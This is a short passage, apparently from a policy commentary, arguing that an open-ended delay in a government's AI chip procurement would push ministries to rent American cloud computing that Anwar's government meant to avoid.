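An open-ended delay would be worse than buying from an American company or holding a well-designed second tender. Ministries that need AI will not wait for the government to pick a chip, and many would probably rent computing from the American cloud companies that Anwar set out to avoid.
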